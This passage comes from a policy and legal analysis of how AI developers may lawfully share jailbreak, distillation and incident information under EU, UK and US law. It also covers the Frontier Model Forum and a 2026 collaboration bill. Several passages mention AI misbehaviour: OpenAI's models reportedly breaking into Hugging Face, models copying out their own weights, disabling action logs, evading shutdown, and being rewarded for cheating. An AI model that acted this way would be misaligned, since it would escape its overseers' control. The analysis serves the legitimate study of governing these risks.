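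| Significant incident | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others | An intruder copies the weights of a developer's best model |

The European definition of a cyber threat is broader than the American one. It does not require an "unauthorized effort", so a lawyer would not have to decide whether OpenAI's models made an effort when they broke into Hugging Face. It also covers harm to users and other people, which gives a developer a better argument that a jailbreak is a threat.

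But a broad definition is less useful in Europe, because the EU grants no immunity to sharing that meets it. Meeting the definition shows only that governments encourage such sharing.

The definition of a significant incident matters more, because a company must report any incident that meets it. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. Alder would almost certainly have to report stolen weights at once if NIS2 covered it, because the theft could cause it severe financial loss. California law would not require a report of the theft until somebody was hurt.

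NIS2 protects companies that report to the authorities. The "mere act of notification" must not increase a company's liability, and a voluntary report must not create new obligations for it. Article 29 gives no similar protection to companies that share information with each other. Under the directive's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, sharing arrangements should follow EU competition and data protection rules.

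### The financial sector's version

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) takes the same approach. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, and Article 45 lets them exchange threat information within trusted communities to strengthen their defences. *Information Sharing Arrangements Notification Process* (2024), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, calls membership "an encouraged practice".

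Members must still respect business confidentiality, data protection law and guidelines on competition policy. An arrangement can also include the members' technology suppliers, so a developer whose model a bank uses might take part, but this would not give it an exemption.

### How Article 101 applies to a warning

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), which explain how it assesses exchanges of information, state that "Article 101 continues to apply" where a law merely encourages companies to share or leaves them to choose what to share.

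A single message can be enough to breach Article 101. It is stricter than American law here because the Commission presumes that a company uses any commercially sensitive information it receives from a competitor, unless the company clearly objects or reports the disclosure to the authorities. If Alder's warning to a French rival mentioned next month's prices, the rival should object immediately.

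The most important question is whether the information is commercially sensitive. The Commission counts prices, costs, capacity, customers and strategy as sensitive, but generally not technical data that has no strategic value and benefits consumers. The wording of a jailbreak probably isn't sensitive, because a rival can't use it to set prices. Sharing a description of what an unreleased model can do is much riskier, because the Commission has treated exchanges about future product features that matter to consumers as restrictions "by object", which means it does not have to prove any effect on the market.

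#### Sharing information about customers

Suspicious accounts are harder to classify because they belong to customers. The Commission gives the example of online marketplaces, which may protect consumers by telling each other about sellers of counterfeit goods. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered a register through which Spanish lenders would share information about borrowers. It held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify each other, and all of them can join on equal terms.

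A small group of leading AI developers would struggle to meet the first condition, and might struggle with the third because security groups have good reasons to choose their members carefully. In 2022 the Commission dealt with a similar problem at Insurance Ireland, a trade association whose members shared data on insurance claims and held 98 per cent of the market. The association agreed to admit companies on fairer terms.

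Developers that kept jailbreak warnings from a smaller European rival could face the same complaint if the warnings gave them a real commercial advantage, for example because business customers prefer models that are hard to misuse. They could reduce this risk by sharing the warnings with any developer that meets published requirements for secure storage and staff vetting.

#### When technical talks go too far

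Technical cooperation between competitors can become a cartel. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, at technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers could lawfully discuss much of the technology, but they could not agree on how well their products would perform.

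Developers could make the same mistake while comparing jailbreaks. If each worries that customers will leave when its model refuses too many requests, they might agree that none will make its safeguards stricter than the others', which would restrict competition on safety. An agreement to strengthen their safeguards together would be easier to defend, but they would still be coordinating a feature of their products.

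#### Justifying an exchange

An exchange that restricts competition is still lawful under Article 101(3) if it meets four conditions. It must bring benefits, such as better products, and give consumers a fair share of them. The restriction must be necessary to achieve those benefits, and it must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The companies must prove that all four conditions are met.

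A warning about an attack has a good chance of meeting these conditions, because it can protect the recipient's customers. The Commission often recommends sharing averages or totals instead of individual data, but these would not help a developer block a jailbreak. The developers would have to show that each detail they shared was necessary, which would be harder for account names than for the jailbreak itself.

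Companies could once ask the European Commission to approve an agreement in advance. According to the International Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the revised EC Horizontal BERs and HGL* (2023), the Commission issued comfort letters and formal exemption decisions. Regulation 1/2003 ended that system, and companies now have to assess their own agreements. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind courts.

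EU competition law exempts some joint research between competitors, but normally only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. Two small developers could use this exemption to develop a jailbreak detector together. The exemption was not designed for ongoing exchanges of warnings, and the largest developers may exceed the market-share limit.

Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Injured customers and competitors can also sue in national courts, but they recover only their actual loss, not treble damages. A purely technical warning seems to carry little risk of a fine or a lawsuit.

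### Personal data

The 2015 Act overrides privacy laws, but European companies have no equivalent protection because NIS2 requires them to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Email addresses, account names and often internet addresses are personal data, even when they belong to an attacker.

A developer would usually rely on its legitimate interests, which are a lawful basis for using personal data unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, and NIS2's preamble extends this to sharing arrangements. The GDPR is still stricter than the 2015 Act's duty to remove personal information, because under the GDPR a company must be able to justify all the personal data it sends.

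In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. This is of limited help when developers share hashed account addresses, because a rival receives them in order to match them with its own customers, and each match identifies somebody. A developer can avoid most of these problems by sending a jailbreak's wording with names and other personal details removed.

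### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

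Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

This definition does not mention stolen weights. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, largely fills the gap for developers that follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused. It sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

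| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

If Alder had signed the code, it would therefore have to report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody was hurt. A developer that had not signed could argue that the theft alone was not a serious incident. The AI Office could reply that losing such valuable files was serious harm to property.

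These rules cover what a developer tells the authorities, who must keep confidential information secret. Neither the AI Act nor the code protects a developer that gives a competitor the same information.

The Commission proposed changes to several of these laws in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amended the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. As the National Law Review reported, it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of those systems have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but it will have little effect until then. The postponement does not cover general-purpose models, whose developers have had reporting duties since August 2025.

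Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025) is a copy of NIS2 marked with the European Commission's proposed changes. The main change would let companies report an incident under several laws at once through a single European portal. This would reduce paperwork but would not affect the competition rules on telling a rival about an incident.

### The United Kingdom

British competition law closely resembles European law, because Parliament modelled Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 on Article 101. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on agreements between competitors in August 2023, including a section on information exchange. Mondaq's *New EC Draft HBERs And UK Draft Horizontal Guidelines Shape Horizontal Agreements* reports signs of divergence between the EU and UK drafts on joint purchasing and sustainability. The CMA does not appear to have issued guidance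 specifically on sharing information about cyber threats.

Ministers could create an exemption fairly quickly. The Competition Act lets them exclude agreements from Chapter I for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets share information about stock during the pandemic, but no such order covers AI security.

British data protection law is slightly more favourable to sharing than EU law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies use personal data where necessary to detect or prevent crime, without weighing that purpose against the person's interests. This would help a developer share details of an account used for hacking, but probably not details of an account that only broke the developer's terms of service.

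Parliament is also revising the rules on reporting incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover cloud services, data centres, and companies that manage other companies' IT. Its definition of an incident includes events merely capable of having an adverse effect. One proposal in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a list of amendments for the House of Lords, would have limited the definition to events likely to have such an effect.

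The bill would require companies to send a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, and then to tell any customers the incident had probably harmed. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026. The Lords were due to debate the bill again on 7 December.

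Several proposals on AI concern what companies tell the government, and would not exempt an exchange between rivals from the Competition Act. In February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer moved an amendment on incidents in which machine-learning systems fail in new ways, even if somebody prevents the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). In October the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that a new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

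### A jailbreak shared across three countries

Suppose engineers at Alder's London laboratory find a story that gets Alder's model to write ransomware. Four customer accounts have already used it. The engineers think the story will also work on a model made by Cèdre, a rival in Paris.

They first tell Alder's headquarters in California. This raises no competition problem, because the law treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as one business. They then send Cèdre the story, a rule for blocking it and the email addresses of the four accounts. Cèdre replies with three variations of the story, along with figures showing how often each one defeats the model Cèdre plans to release in March. It also suggests that both companies make their filters equally strict, so that neither loses customers to the other.

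| What they share | In an American court | Under EU and British law |
|---|---|---|
| The story, its variations and the blocking rule | Probably protected while the 2015 Act is in force | Probably lawful, but with no immunity |
| The four email addresses | Protected if needed to recognise the attackers | Lawful only with a basis in data protection law, and possibly commercially sensitive |
| Figures on Cèdre's unreleased model | Probably not protected, because Alder doesn't need them to block the story | Risky, because they may reveal future product features |
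| A promise to make filters equally strict | Probably not protected | Risky, because it limits competition on product features |

America's 2015 Act can protect Cèdre as well as Alder, because its definition of a private entity excludes foreign governments and organisations they control, but not foreign companies in general. If a customer sued both developers in California for exchanging the story, both could rely on it.

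The American antitrust exemption covers only federal and state law, so it would not give a French judge grounds to dismiss a customer's claim against the developers under Article 101. The CMA and the European Commission could also investigate. Sending the information from California would not remove these risks, because British and European competition law can apply to foreign conduct that affects their markets.

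Developers also need a lawful basis for sharing personal data, such as the email addresses. Britain and the EU each recognise the other's data protection as adequate, so developers can send the addresses between London and Paris without special transfer arrangements. If Cèdre sends customer data to California, it needs an additional safeguard, such as standard contract terms approved by the Commission or Alder's membership of the EU–US data transfer framework.

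Alder and Cèdre can reduce most of these risks by limiting the exchange to the story, its variations and the blocking rule. They should also restrict it to staff at each company who have no role in commercial decisions, a group the Commission calls a "clean team". Cèdre could instead send the story to France's national cybersecurity agency under NIS2's voluntary reporting provisions. The report would have some legal protection, but the agency would decide whether and when to warn anyone else.

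If the jailbreak worked only for questions about nerve agents, the 2015 Act would probably not protect sharing it, even in California. The European analysis would hardly change, because whether the exchange is legal under Article 101 depends on its effect on competition, not on whether the jailbreak is a cybersecurity threat.

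## How AI developers have cooperated so far

American companies exchanged security warnings long before Congress passed the 2015 Act. In 1998 President Clinton issued a directive encouraging critical industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), and financial companies opened theirs, FS-ISAC, the next year. AI developers have no established ISAC with broad membership. Their main channel is a private agreement among six large companies, which have published little about what they exchange.

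### How a sharing centre works

Suppose criminals send a bank's staff fake invoices that contain malware. The bank gives the sender's address and a signature that identifies the malware to FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing centre. Analysts at the centre check the report, remove the bank's name if it wants to stay anonymous, and pass the warning to other members, who load the address and signature into their security software.

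The bank can limit who sees the warning by attaching a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use around the world. Red means that only direct recipients may see the warning. Amber means they may also share it with colleagues and clients who need it, and green means they may share it with others in the same field. Companies respect these labels mostly because a company that leaks warnings soon stops receiving them. The 2015 Act also requires recipients to obey any lawful restriction the sender attaches.

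The centres could do useful work without the Act. In September 2012 attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic. FS-ISAC raised its threat level to "high", and banks exchanged details of the attacks through the centre, although no statute exempted them from antitrust law. So companies can share information without legal protection, but they may share less, or more slowly.

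### Whether legal protection increases sharing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the 2015 Act two months before its first expiry date. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between federal and nonfederal entities. Supporters of renewal can fairly cite this finding, but it does not show how much companies share with each other. GAO drew on earlier audits, which mainly checked whether seven federal agencies had followed the Act's rules.

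GAO also credited the 2015 Act with providing new tools, and wrote that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share threat information. That can only be true of sharing with the government, because financial firms had been sharing such information with each other through FS-ISAC since 1999. The best-known tool is Automated Indicator Sharing, a federal system that sends indicators directly between computers. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Department of Homeland Security was already building it under other legal powers, and that it mostly distributes indicators from government agencies. The number of users has fallen by 65 per cent from its peak in 2020.

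Legal protection has not removed every obstacle to sharing. In 2023, when the Act had been in force for over seven years, GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven other organisations about sharing and found six problems that were each named by at least a third of them. All 14 agencies said they had not fully solved these problems in their sectors. GAO's 2025 review mentions threat data stuck in classified systems and data that arrived late or was of poor quality, problems that an antitrust exemption does not help with.

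Companies' behaviour is the best evidence that legal protection matters. In the summer of 2025 Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, flew its members' heads of security to Washington to ask Congress to renew the Act. Amy Shuart, its vice president for technology, said in CyberScoop's *Here's what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month* that if the Act lapsed, a company's chief lawyer would decide whether to share information, instead of its head of security.

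### The estimate of an 80 to 90 per cent fall

Supporters of the Act often repeat an estimate that its expiry would cut sharing by 80 to 90 per cent. The earliest public source appears to be Emily Park, a Democratic staff member on the Senate homeland security committee, who spoke at an event in July 2025. CyberScoop quotes her as expecting "maybe an 80 to 90% reduction" in raw flows of threat information, which she also qualified with "roughly, potentially". She gave no calculation in the quoted remarks. People who repeated the figure often left out her qualifiers and the fact that she was referring only to raw flows.

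CyberScoop described the estimate as on the high side and noted that some organisations giving such warnings benefit from the Act. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance warned of a "considerable blow" to cybersecurity in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (Daniel, 2025). He told CyberScoop that some of the discussion was hypothetical, though legal experts considered the risks realistic.

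Raw volume is also a poor measure of useful sharing, because ten million outdated internet addresses may be less helpful than one good description of a new attack. Volume can fall sharply for reasons unrelated to the law. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators in the federal automated system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Act was in force throughout that period.

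The lapse of autumn 2025 could have tested the estimate, but nobody seems to have published a before-and-after count of what companies sent each other. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reports that some companies said they would keep sharing and others avoided the question. In *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised companies to keep reviewing their practices even after Congress had revived the Act. This evidence suggests that a lapse makes companies more cautious, but it does not support a figure as precise as 80 to 90 per cent. Congress also revived the Act after only six weeks, before many companies would have rewritten their policies.

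### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its mandate included setting up secure ways to share information about AI risks. Before it had a formal agreement, the Forum helped members notify researchers at other companies of findings before publishing them. These included several jailbreaks Anthropic had discovered and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models.

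On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and establish "necessary legal protections". Sharing is voluntary and limited to members, and the information must concern a serious risk to national security or public safety. The Forum does not appear to have published the agreement, so outsiders do not know what happens to a member that leaks a warning or uses it commercially.

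The agreement covers three categories of information. The 2015 Act's definitions fit some of these categories better than others, and no court has ruled on any of the results in this table.

| Category | Probably within the 2015 Act | Rests on ordinary antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning | Jailbreaks that also help hackers, and text planted secretly to control a model | Jailbreaks that only produce other forbidden answers, such as instructions for nerve agents |
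| Threats, such as attempts to enter or manipulate a model | Break-ins, stolen accounts and tricks for extracting hidden reasoning | Possibly the copying of ordinary answers, where the Act's reach is uncertain |
| Capabilities of concern | A particular software flaw that a model has found | A model's general skill at hacking, ability to help with biological weapons, or ability to act autonomously |

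Members can still lawfully share most of what appears in the last column, but they cannot rely on the Act if a customer sues over the exchange.

### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that its members had successfully shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A developer can run a whole repository of jailbreaks against its own model to see which ones work. According to the Forum, its legal and technical systems keep the exchanges confidential, protect members' intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

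Beyond warnings, the members have used the agreement to develop test data for "dual-use" prompts and guidance on how models should answer them. These prompts could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. For example, the answer to a question about how a virus spreads between ferrets could help a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist.

This work carries more antitrust risk than sharing a jailbreak, because companies that promised to refuse the same questions would be making an agreement about their products. Guidance that each company can adopt or ignore is safer, and resembles the voluntary standards that many industries write.

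Nearly everything the public knows about these exchanges comes from the Forum, which its members fund. The Forum has not published how many warnings they exchanged, how quickly, or whether all six contributed, and it has not described an attack that a warning prevented. Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret is justified, because a published collection would help attackers, but it is harder to justify withholding simple figures such as the number of warnings in a year and the usual delay between discovering a problem and telling the other members. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how often engineers use the channel.

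### Sharing information about distillation

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. It described the collaboration as rare. The story, which Bloomberg Law carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), appeared about six weeks after the last of the three companies' own disclosures about Chinese laboratories.

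On 4 June, two months after the headline suggested that the companies were fighting the copying together, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, described much more limited cooperation to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Representative Vince Fong asked what the United States should do about its potential dependence on Chinese models. Meserole answered that the lead of American models had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to four to six months, and that he thought distillation was part of the reason.

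He then said that the information needed to stop distillation was spread across many companies. He added that antitrust concerns had made the Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and said, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it."

This is consistent with Bloomberg's report, because companies can tell each other how to recognise copying without discussing joint countermeasures, which carry more antitrust risk. The Forum seems to have discussed only how to recognise copying.

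The testimony has limits as evidence. Meserole said he could speak only for the Forum, so two members may have discussed countermeasures privately. He also did not say which countermeasures the lawyers had ruled out. When the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, returned to antitrust later in the hearing, Meserole blamed a "lack of clarity" about what companies may do rather than a legal prohibition.

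In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, which is less than an exemption. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also asked when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he avoided recommending particular legislation.

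Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, testified at the same hearing that in January Google had disrupted a residential proxy network called IPIDEA. Such networks route traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from ordinary households. She said more than 500 groups of attackers had used IPIDEA, some of them for distillation. Google did not need an agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic to do this, though both probably benefited.

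### Exchanges that the government runs

AI developers also share information with the federal government, which avoids much of the antitrust problem because a government agency is not a competitor. CISA works with companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. In 2024 it ran two exercises in which officials and companies talked through an imaginary attack involving an AI system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists the exercises' aims, which included finding out what each side would need to tell the other.

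The agency used what it learned to write a guide to voluntary reporting, which it published in January 2025, six days before President Trump took office. At the time, Republican senators were calling for the agency to be abolished. Alex Levinson, head of security at Scale AI, which supplies training data, said in Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) that his company would keep sharing information with its partners even if the government dismantled the programme.

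Many developers also deal individually with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. In May 2026 the department agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceXAI) to examine their models before release. These arrangements can include companies outside the Forum. But a developer's report to the government reaches rivals only if officials pass it on, and they may be slow to do so, especially if they have classified part of it.

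Joint meetings between several companies and government officials have become harder to arrange. A framework called the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council legally protected these discussions for almost 20 years, but the administration ended it in 2025. FDD reported in February 2026 that companies did not know whether the framework's planned replacement, ANCHOR, would protect them in the same way.

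### The planned centre for AI threats

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first such centre to cover a technology used in every industry rather than a single industry. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals or power companies to a new kind of attack.

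In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that agencies were circulating a draft memorandum on the centre and considering several designs, but had no timeline. The government does not appear to have opened the centre since. AI-ISAC, a private organisation with the same name, is separate from the federal project. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the organisation's opening in Florida that October.

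Andersen wanted to design the centre well enough that companies would not later create "a separate, parallel group". The largest developers already have such a group, the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, made a similar case in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The Forum and IT-ISAC would both lose some influence to a new centre, but the argument is sound because trust between security teams takes years to develop.

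A new centre would not give its members extra legal protection, because protection under the 2015 Act depends on what the information describes and why a company shares it, not on which organisation passes it on.

In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, the US president told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which ones to fix first. This could prevent five companies from using AI to find the same flaw and each reporting it separately to the software's maker.

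Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had exaggerated what the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, could achieve, though it might help organisations decide which flaws to repair first. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government clearinghouses fail because their information comes too late to be useful. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts also warned that the White House's AI task force could struggle without CISA, which is not a member.

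The clearinghouse deals with flaws in software, most of which count as security vulnerabilities under the 2015 Act. It was not designed to alert one AI developer when someone is copying another's model.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Ogles told the June hearing that roughly 50 large companies had received the model. OpenAI has a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

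Glasswing raises fewer antitrust problems than an exchange between developers, because it is mainly a relationship between a supplier and its customers. A bank that uses Mythos to examine its own payment system does not have to share information with other banks. Anthropic also decided on its own to restrict the model, so that decision involved no agreement with a rival.

Finding flaws has proved much easier than fixing them. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, testified that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos and that only about 90 of them, or 6 per cent, had been repaired. The programme was then two months old, and careful testing of a repair can take weeks, so the share should have risen since. But many widely used software projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't suddenly deal with hundreds of reports. Cable wanted Congress to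 pay for rewriting important open-source software to eliminate whole classes of flaws.

The benefits also depend on who receives the model. Representative Seth Magaziner said large financial institutions had told him they used it to find thousands of unknown flaws. A small-town water company did not have that opportunity. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, similarly warned that under the June executive order, companies on good terms with the administration could get the best security tools while others remained exposed.

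### Who is left out

The Forum's six members include most of the leading American developers, but Just Security points out that they do not include SpaceXAI or any start-up or smaller company. A start-up may need warnings more than Google does because it has fewer people to look for attacks. It is also less able to pay lawyers to negotiate its own sharing agreement. Members lose out too, because a copyist whom all six have blocked can move to a developer that never heard about him.

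Another gap is that the Forum's agreement does not cover every company involved in an incident. In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI belongs to the Forum but Hugging Face does not, so the agreement gave OpenAI no ready channel for warning the company most affected. Firms that host models, rent out computing power or resell access may also notice an attack before the model's developer does.

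The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. It has reason to expand carefully, because each new participant could leak a jailbreak. But excluding smaller competitors can create an antitrust problem in America as well as in Europe. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down rules that let members of a news agency keep their competitors out.

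The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that these three members want to create a standards body for AI safety by early 2027, without government oversight. In 2004 Congress extended the partial protection for joint research to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. The three developers could therefore still face triple damages, and one class action already accuses them of coordinating a slowdown.

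Foreign developers are also outside the Forum. It is unlikely to admit the Chinese laboratories that its members accuse of copying, though DeepSeek's engineers presumably find jailbreaks that would also work on American models. The absence of Mistral, the leading French developer, is harder to explain on security grounds. The 2015 Act does not require Mistral's exclusion, because it can protect exchanges with a foreign company. But American export controls can treat giving technical information to a foreigner as an export, so a member would have to check those controls as well as antitrust law before sending Mistral a warning.

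## The 2026 bill to protect collaboration on AI security risks

Meserole told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept the Frontier Model Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation. Seven weeks later, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) and Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) introduced a bill to remove those concerns.

The collaboration bill would create an antitrust exemption for companies that work together on six kinds of AI security risk. They could exchange information and assistance, as they can for cybersecurity threats under the 2015 Act. They could also agree to delay a model, which the 2015 Act does not protect.

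### The six covered risks

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* defines a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" as the potential for AI to do or suffer at least one of six things. The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

| Risk | What the definition requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Hostile states | A covered nation, or an entity it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that poses "a significant threat to the national security" | A Russian state company secretly trains a model to plan missile strikes |
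| (B) Weapons | AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A model guides a novice through growing a dangerous virus |
| (C) Critical infrastructure | AI disrupts infrastructure in a way reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security or on national public health or safety | An agent that manages a power grid shuts part of it down |
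| (D) Loss of oversight | AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, control or stop it | A model disables the software that records its actions |
| (E) Self-improvement | AI improves AI autonomously, creating a substantial risk of (A) to (D) | A model trains a successor that evades shutdown |
| (F) Unauthorised access | AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of (A) to (E), or that a covered nation or its entity directs, controls or benefits from | A contractor copies a model's weights for a Chinese state laboratory |

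The bill's official title mentions frontier models, but these definitions apply to AI of any size. They also refer to AI's potential, so developers can warn each other before anyone has done harm.

Several of the risks do not involve an attack on a computer. If Alder's tests show that its model could help a novice grow a virus, the 2015 Act does not protect a warning to Birch, but the bill would, under (B). It is doubtful whether OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded its models for cheating counts as a cyber threat indicator. The finding would fit much better under (D), because it helps explain how the models escaped control.

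#### Unauthorised access

The bill defines "unauthorized access" to include unauthorised use, and gives three examples. The first is copying weights or other non-public information about a model. The second is "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". The third is compromising a model's integrity, reliability or security, for instance through a backdoor or manipulated training data.

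Under this definition a developer would no longer have to argue that a model's abilities are confidential, which is the weakest part of its case under the 2015 Act. The definition also seems to cover someone who distils a model through a paid account. He could answer that the definition gives querying only as an example of unauthorised access, so his querying is covered only if it was unauthorised. He would certainly be right if the developer had sold him a licence to distil the model.

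Unauthorised access is a covered risk only if it also has one of the consequences in (A) to (E) or a link to a covered nation.

### Exchanging information and assistance

The bill's first protection lets non-federal entities exchange any information or assistance "relating to" a covered risk. Non-federal entities include companies, universities and state governments, so a start-up outside the Frontier Model Forum could take part. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff.

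The bill would let Alder send Birch its virus test, the results and two biologists to help run the test, as long as the companies acted in good faith and solely to address the risk. Developers would not have to fit a warning into a list of indicators or show that each detail was necessary to describe a threat.

This protection does not permit companies to fix prices, divide up a market, monopolise it, organise a boycott, or exchange price or cost information. The 2015 Act's list also includes exchanging customer lists and information about future competitive planning, but the bill's list omits both.

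The omission would help developers share warnings about suspicious accounts, because a plaintiff could not defeat the exemption just by calling the warnings a customer list. It would also help them discuss delaying a release, which they can hardly do without mentioning their release plans. But an exchange of customer lists or plans would still need an exclusive security purpose. If Alder sent Birch its whole release schedule when only one model posed a risk, Alder would struggle to show that its purpose was exclusively security.

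### Agreeing to delay or limit a model

The second protection lets companies coordinate, or make agreements, to reduce a covered risk by delaying or otherwise limiting an AI model's release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation.

Before acting, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so Alder and Birch could send the notice and stop training on the same day. A lack of reply from the department would not protect them from a lawsuit.

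The department could use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction. It would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might not learn why a model was late.

Just Security gives an example of how developers might use this protection. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release frontier models. Several developers might want to give officials more time, but each might worry about losing customers to the others if it waited. The bill would let them all agree to delay their releases.

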